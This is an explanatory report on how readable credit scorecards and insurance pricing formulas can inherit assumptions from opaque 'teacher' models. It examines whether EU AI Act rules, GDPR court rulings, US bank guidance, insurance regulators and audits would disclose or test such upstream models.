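### Human labels and readable rules

A lender might train its table on the past verdicts of loan officers, whose reasoning is also opaque. If the lender then described the table as learned from repayments, it would mislead readers in much the same way as lender B does.

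If it described the table truthfully, readers could attribute the verdicts to people who can answer for them. Selbst and Barocas point out that the parties to a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. An officer might rationalise, but a lawyer can compare the answers with the files, and the employer can change the officer's instructions. B's developers could also testify about why they used a teacher, perhaps because they had no defaults to learn from, but they could not explain why northerners deserve the penalty. This defence of human labels may not hold if anonymous crowdworkers supplied them, because there may be nobody to question. A lender that called the result expert judgement would then be giving it undeserved credit too.

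Another objection is that people can challenge a readable rule whatever its source. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and may create distrust, because they let users decide for themselves whether to trust them. For example, the 1928 score, which predicted whether offenders would break the terms of their release, gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". People can object to those points without knowing where they came from.

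Reading a model's rules can expose assumptions that look wrong. Selbst and Barocas argue that readers judge a rule by intuition, which can reject valid patterns because they are unfamiliar and accept false ones because they fit existing beliefs. If B's teacher had penalised people for owning a piano, somebody would probably have asked why. A penalty for living in a poorer district or using a prepaid phone sounds plausible, and more so to a reader who believes it came from repayment records. In a hypothetical lawsuit that Selbst and Barocas describe, an engineer has to explain why a credit model uses social media data and can only answer that "the data says so". If B's engineer gave that answer, the court would take "the data" to mean repayment records, when the penalty actually came from the teacher.

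### Does the case for interpretable models cover students?

Rudin mainly argues that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. A student fully meets this standard. Rudin also proposes a rule for some high-stakes decisions that nobody may deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Lender B would satisfy this rule because it deploys only a points table.

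Rudin's argument does not cover where the labels came from. The method behind the three-rule list and McTavish and colleagues' program both minimise the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty for size. With teacher labels, a "misclassified" case is one on which the student disagrees with the teacher, so minimising the same formula favours fidelity to the teacher instead of accuracy. Rudin accepts the use of opaque models in analysing data, for example to find out how accurate a model could be, but says that they are not generally the final goal.

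Rudin also distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A's table gives some evidence of both, while B's table explains only how the model works. Rudin writes of opaque automated systems in medicine that "we must also trust the full database on which they were trained". This applies equally to a readable student.

Rudin and colleagues argue that building an interpretable model helps here, because developers always discover problems in their data while doing so. In an earlier project on New York's electrical grid, this led Rudin's team to correct the dataset and drop false assumptions about how the data had been produced. But an applicant sees only the finished table, not the data the developers worked with. Developers who use teacher labels may also see fewer warning signs, since they have nothing to investigate when the table matches its teacher perfectly.

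### What disclosure changes

Disclosure defeats the first premise, because readers who know that a table imitates an opaque model will not assume that it was derived from repayments. This objection succeeds as long as the disclosure is specific and reaches the people who rely on the table. A note to the regulator does not inform an applicant, and "developed using machine learning" would describe both lenders' tables. B would have to state that its points reproduce another model's predictions and that nobody has compared the northern penalty with repayments.

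The third premise still holds then. Readers would know that every line came from the teacher, but not that the line for job tenure is right and the one for the north is wrong, so they would have equal reason to doubt both. Being honest could therefore make readers trust the correct part of B's table less, which gives B a motive to say as little as possible, or to lend to some of the people it now refuses and test each line. Until it runs that test, B will keep refusing northerners with long tenure, however openly it describes the table.

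## What do audits and laws ask about models further up the chain?

Lender B has a motive to say little about its teacher, so its applicants may depend on regulators or auditors to find out that it existed. All four routes matter here, and the relevant kind of transparency is about where the data came from. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of the teacher, but the relevant duties start only in December 2027 and may not cover a points table. American bank supervisors put more weight on comparing predictions with outcomes, which can expose a false penalty without revealing its source.

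### Europe's rules on training data

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the rules on training data as amended in July 2026, requires developers to manage the origin of their data and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and enrichment. It also covers "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data are supposed to measure. A lender that labelled a column of a teacher model's predictions "defaulted" would be wrong about where the data came from, how they were prepared and what they measure.

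Training data must also be as free of errors as possible. Whether a teacher label is an error depends on what the lender says the column measures. For a northerner with long job tenure, a label of 0.20 accurately records what lender B's teacher predicted, but it is twice the applicant's true risk.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a developer's technical documentation to describe the steps of development, including any use of "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". If a lender trained its own teacher model, that phrase does not apply, but training the teacher is still a step the lender has to describe. The documentation must also include datasheets on the training data that cover its provenance, how the developer obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures.

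A complete file would therefore show every route. It would cover labels under labelling procedures, synthetic records under provenance, and filtering under cleaning and selection. Model-made features would appear in the required account of how software components feed into each other. But the file is for the authorities, and applicants have no general right to read it. Developers of credit scores also check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

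None of this binds a lender yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 (originally August 2026) for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so lender B has a reason to finish its table early.

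One of the amendments could help auditors. It extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A lender would need this kind of permission to check its table for bias using a second copy that includes ethnic origin.

### Is a points table an AI system?

The duties apply only to AI systems, and a readable score may not be one. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign of this. Most points tables come from logistic regression, and lenders have used them for decades.

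*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over this case, logistic regression in credit scoring, had delayed the guidelines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it serves to improve mathematical optimisation, and that regression otherwise falls within the Act.

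The narrower reading fits the guidelines better. Their examples of excluded systems are a model that speeds up weather simulations and one that helps a satellite allocate bandwidth, neither of which judges people. The guidelines also list learning from labelled data as an AI technique, and a lender fits a scorecard this way. But the guidelines rule out any automatic answer, so a lender could still argue that its table is exempt.

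If that argument succeeded, distillation would remove the duty to disclose the teacher. A lender that used its opaque model to refuse loans would clearly be running a high-risk system. It could then fit a regression to the model's predictions, retire the model, and keep the same northern penalty without having to give the authorities any documentation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a rule against avoiding the AI Act by splitting a system into parts. If the joint outputs of several AI systems materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. This should cover a language model that rates every new applicant's repayment plan. It is much less clear that the rule covers a teacher model that labelled old records and was then retired, because it produces no output about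 new applicants.

Under the draft, the high-risk duties also don't cover some opaque models that select data. A system meant mainly for detecting fraud is not high-risk, even if a lender uses its output in assessing credit. A fraud filter would therefore be exempt even if it discarded too many northern borrowers who had repaid. If the scorecard is an AI system, its developer would still have to document the filtering as a cleaning step.

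### When an upstream score is the decision

Courts have already applied European data-protection law one step up the chain. With some exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. People subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

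The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in CJEU (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

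The ruling could also apply to an opaque model that supplies a feature. Suppose an outside firm sells the lender its realism rating, worth ten points. The cutoff is 60, so the rating decides the outcome for an applicant with 55 points from the other four questions but makes no difference to someone with 40 or 65. If most applicants are well away from the cutoff, the lender probably does not draw strongly on the rating, but it would if the rating were worth 60 points.

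Lender B's teacher model is further removed from the decision, because it scored 1,000 earlier applicants but never the person B is now refusing. The judges' concern about gaps in protection could support a wider reading of their ruling, since this applicant also cannot get the relevant information. But the ruling rests on a score for the individual concerned, and extending it to a teacher model no longer in use would take a new ruling.

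### What the applicant can have explained

In February 2025, the same court ruled on how much a company must explain. After an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

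A lender with a points table can easily meet this standard. Lender B would tell a refused northerner with long tenure that the district added ten percentage points to their predicted risk, and that they would have got the loan if they lived elsewhere. The Viennese court that referred the case also asked whether companies must explain the origin of the parameters or input variables. The Court of Justice gave a general answer and did not rule separately on that question.

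B could argue that it has explained how it used the applicant's data, and that the origin of the points concerns other people's data. Its argument would be weaker if it said the points came from repayments. The court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the customer's actual profile and the one the company had described to her, so a false account of the procedure should not satisfy the right to an explanation. That right may therefore protect applicants from being misled about the teacher without entitling them to be told it exists.

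SCHUFA has since introduced a readable score. It says the score runs from 100 to 999 points, is based on twelve criteria, and is the first completely transparent credit score in the world. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched, and SCHUFA expected half of all customers to switch by the end of 2026.

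The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), has collected complaints about the new score. Some people's ratings fell from "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although their finances had not changed, and one called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints do not show how common this is, since satisfied customers rarely write in, but they are consistent with a score that people can read without being able to tell what lies behind it. Someone can add up the points for the twelve criteria and see where some are missing, but the points alone do not show whether a criterion's value came from repayments, an older score or expert judgement.

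### American banks and refused borrowers

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other agencies. The OCC issued it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Several of the guidance's recommendations are relevant to a teacher model. Banks should document their assumptions and how they selected data, and consider how their models depend on one another or share data. They should understand the development data behind the products they buy, whether those are complete models, single parameter values or datasets. They should also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, known in the guidance as outcomes analysis.

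Outcomes analysis is the best of these tests for detecting an inherited assumption, because it works even if nobody mentions the teacher. But B refuses every northerner, so there are no northern loan outcomes to compare with its predictions, and an error in a single line of the table may not show up in an overall accuracy figure.

When a model's theory is hard to assess, the guidance also allows a weaker test, in which the bank compares the model with other models. If B's validators chose the teacher for this comparison, the table would match it perfectly and pass. The validators would have measured the table's fidelity to the teacher, but they could easily report it as evidence that the table is sound.

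The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as a language model that rates repayment plans, though the supervisors still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. It also excludes simple arithmetic, but a points table is based on statistical theory and probably counts as a model. The supervisors wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

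The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately requires lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons. The official commentary on the federal rules ties these reasons to the factors a scoring system actually scored. A lender must name such a factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

The notice therefore describes the table accurately but gives no information about the teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher penalised the northern district, and the student passed the penalty on to people with prepaid phones. A refused customer would learn that their phone counted against them, but the notice would not mention the district because the table never scored it.

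### How insurers turn an opaque model into a price formula

Insurers in most countries have to document their pricing for regulators, and many use a readable formula called a generalised linear model. For claim counts, the formula multiplies a baseline rate by one factor for each characteristic of the customer. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) introduces maidrr, a procedure that builds such a formula using an opaque model.

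1. The insurer trains a gradient-boosted ensemble of small trees to predict claims.
2. For each value v of a feature j, it calculates the ensemble's average prediction if every customer had that value: f̄ⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of customer i).
3. It puts values with similar averages into the same group. For each feature, a program chooses the number of groups k that minimises Σ w(v)(f̄ⱼ(v) − group average)² + λ log k, where w(v) is the share of customers with value v and λ is a penalty for complexity. A feature with only one group drops out of the formula.
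4. It does the same for pairs of features that interact strongly in the ensemble.
5. It fits the formula to the recorded claims, using the groups as features. It also uses recorded claims to choose λ.

Henckaerts and colleagues call the result a surrogate, but its factors were fitted to the claims data rather than to the ensemble's predictions. The ensemble influenced it through the selection of features, groups and interactions.

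They tested maidrr on six sets of motor insurance policies, with 67,856 to 677,925 policyholders each. For comparison, they trained a plain linear model and a small tree on the ensemble's predictions. The table gives averages over the six sets, with error measured by Poisson deviance, a standard measure for counts.

| Model | Fitted to | Extra error compared with the ensemble | Range | Fidelity (R²) |
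|---|---|---|---|---|
| maidrr formula | Claims | 0.64% | 0.03% to 1.80% | 0.90 |
| Linear model | Ensemble's predictions | 4.79% | 0.07% to 18.39% | 0.75 |
| Tree, up to four levels | Ensemble's predictions | 1.97% | 0.25% to 4.82% | 0.78 |

The formula matched the ensemble better than the two models trained to imitate it. But the formula also had groups and interactions that the linear model lacked, so this result does not show that claims are better labels than the ensemble's predictions. Fitting the same formula to the ensemble's predictions instead of to claims would settle that question. A formula with groups chosen by an actuary would show how much the ensemble had contributed.

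The small loss of accuracy also hides large differences in predictions for individual customers. Most of the variation in claims is luck, so even a substantial change in predicted risk barely affects the total error. On a Belgian dataset, the formula's extra error was only 0.49%. But among three invented customers, it predicted 36% more than the ensemble for the riskiest, 12% less for the middle one and 18% less for the safest. Premiums rise in proportion to predicted claims, so the choice of model would noticeably change what these customers pay.

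### What the insurance regulator sees

A regulator could check a price by hand using one of the smaller formulas, based on Norwegian data. It predicts 0.09 claims a year for an older man in a medium-risk region with no limit on his mileage. A limit of 8,000 km multiplies this by 0.47, living in the riskiest region multiplies it by 1.26, and having both multiplies it by a further 0.92. The result is about 0.05, or one claim in 20 years. The regulator would also see at once that the formula predicts 72% more claims for women, although European insurers have not been allowed to base prices on sex since 2012.

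The ensemble is not part of this formula, but it can still cause errors. The same Norwegian data contain 41 makes of car, which the procedure reduced to 11 groups. Suppose drivers of one make report 6 claims per 100 policies and drivers of another report 10, but the ensemble wrongly rates the two alike. If the makes are equally common, the formula charges both for 8 claims per 100 policies, a figure the claims support for the pair but not for either make. The regulator could find the mistake with claim counts for each make, but the finished table does not contain them.

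The formula's margins of error are probably also too narrow. The usual calculation treats the groups as fixed in advance, but the ensemble helped choose them using the same claims. The ensemble still influences the factors much less than it would through teacher labels, because each factor must stay close to the claims of the group it describes. By the earlier definition, an insurer that says its factors come from claims is not laundering the ensemble's assumptions.

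Other actuarial uses are closer to distillation. *Effective experience rating for large insurance portfolios via surrogate modeling* (2022) concerns premiums that change with a customer's own claims history. In it, a simple formula imitates premiums calculated by a more complicated model, so the complicated model influences the formula through the training labels.

American insurers file their prices with state regulators. The regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has published a white paper of questions for insurers about predictive models. One group of questions covers "sub-models", which are models whose output feeds into the price formula. Regulators should find out each sub-model's vendor and version and, for a scoring algorithm, which variables it uses and where their data come from.

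The regulator's questions about opaque features are unusually direct. An insurer would have to identify a credit score used in its motor insurance formula, and also a language model's rating of an accident report. The ensemble in maidrr is not a sub-model in this sense, because none of its output goes into the formula. The regulator might still learn about it, since another question covers how the insurer grouped or transformed its data. In Europe, the draft guidelines on the AI Act include life and health insurance in the high-risk category, but no other types of insurance, so motor insurance is excluded.

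### What auditors need to see

Auditors can ask about upstream models before the law requires it. The datasheet template that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 includes a question for dataset creators about whether the data were observed directly or inferred from other data, and gives a model's guesses about people's ages as an example of inferred data. Creators who answer honestly would disclose any teacher labels, imputed incomes or synthetic records. Other questions cover sampling and cleaning.

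In the internal audit framework by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a company's auditors define the scope of the audit, map the people and systems involved, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, test the system and then reflect on the risks. Because the tests come after the documents, auditors who don't know about a teacher model by then may never think to test what it passed on.

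Documentation is often missing. Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A licence is only one part of provenance, and both studies cover public datasets, so they do not show how often lenders record that a model wrote their labels. A private file that no outsider will download may well be documented more like the datasets nobody downloaded than like the popular ones.

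Outside auditors and companies also disagree about access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and see the outputs. They can repeat these queries as often as they like, and the results give them concrete evidence about the system under audit.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access as well as black-box access. White-box access lets them examine a model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data and documentation from its development, along with the company's own test results.

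Because lender B's model is interpretable, anyone who has its points table can read every weight and calculate every output, so the table gives both white-box and black-box access to the student. Neither kind of access is enough to distinguish lender B's table from lender A's, which is identical. An auditor needs access to the development records to learn about the teacher, and needs outcomes to find out whether the northern penalty is false.

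The auditor can use Distill-and-Compare if outcomes are available, even if the lender's records are incomplete. Even the full training file may not reveal the teacher if the auditor has no outcomes. Queries help with an opaque feature that is still in use, such as the realism rating.

### The four routes compared

In the table below, "disclosed" means that someone outside the development team should receive a description of the opaque model's role. "Tested" means that a check could expose a false effect, though it might not reveal the source. The AI Act entries assume that the points table counts as an AI system.

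| Regime | Labels | Feature values | Synthetic records | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Disclosed to authorities | Disclosed to authorities | Disclosed to authorities | Disclosed to authorities |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Missed | Disclosed to the applicant if the decision draws strongly on the model's score | Missed | Missed |
| American bank guidance (not enforceable) | Tested, for borrowers the bank accepts | Missed if the column predicts defaults under a misleading name | Tested, for borrowers the bank accepts | Tested, for borrowers the bank accepts |
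| American refusal notices | Missed | The column is named, but not the model behind it | Missed | Missed |
| NAIC questions for insurers | Depends on how the insurer describes its data | Disclosed to the regulator | Disclosed if the insurer lists its data sources fully | Partly disclosed, through questions on grouping |
| Datasheets (voluntary unless a law requires them) | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
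| Audit by queries alone | Missed | Tested, by altering the inputs | Missed | Missed |
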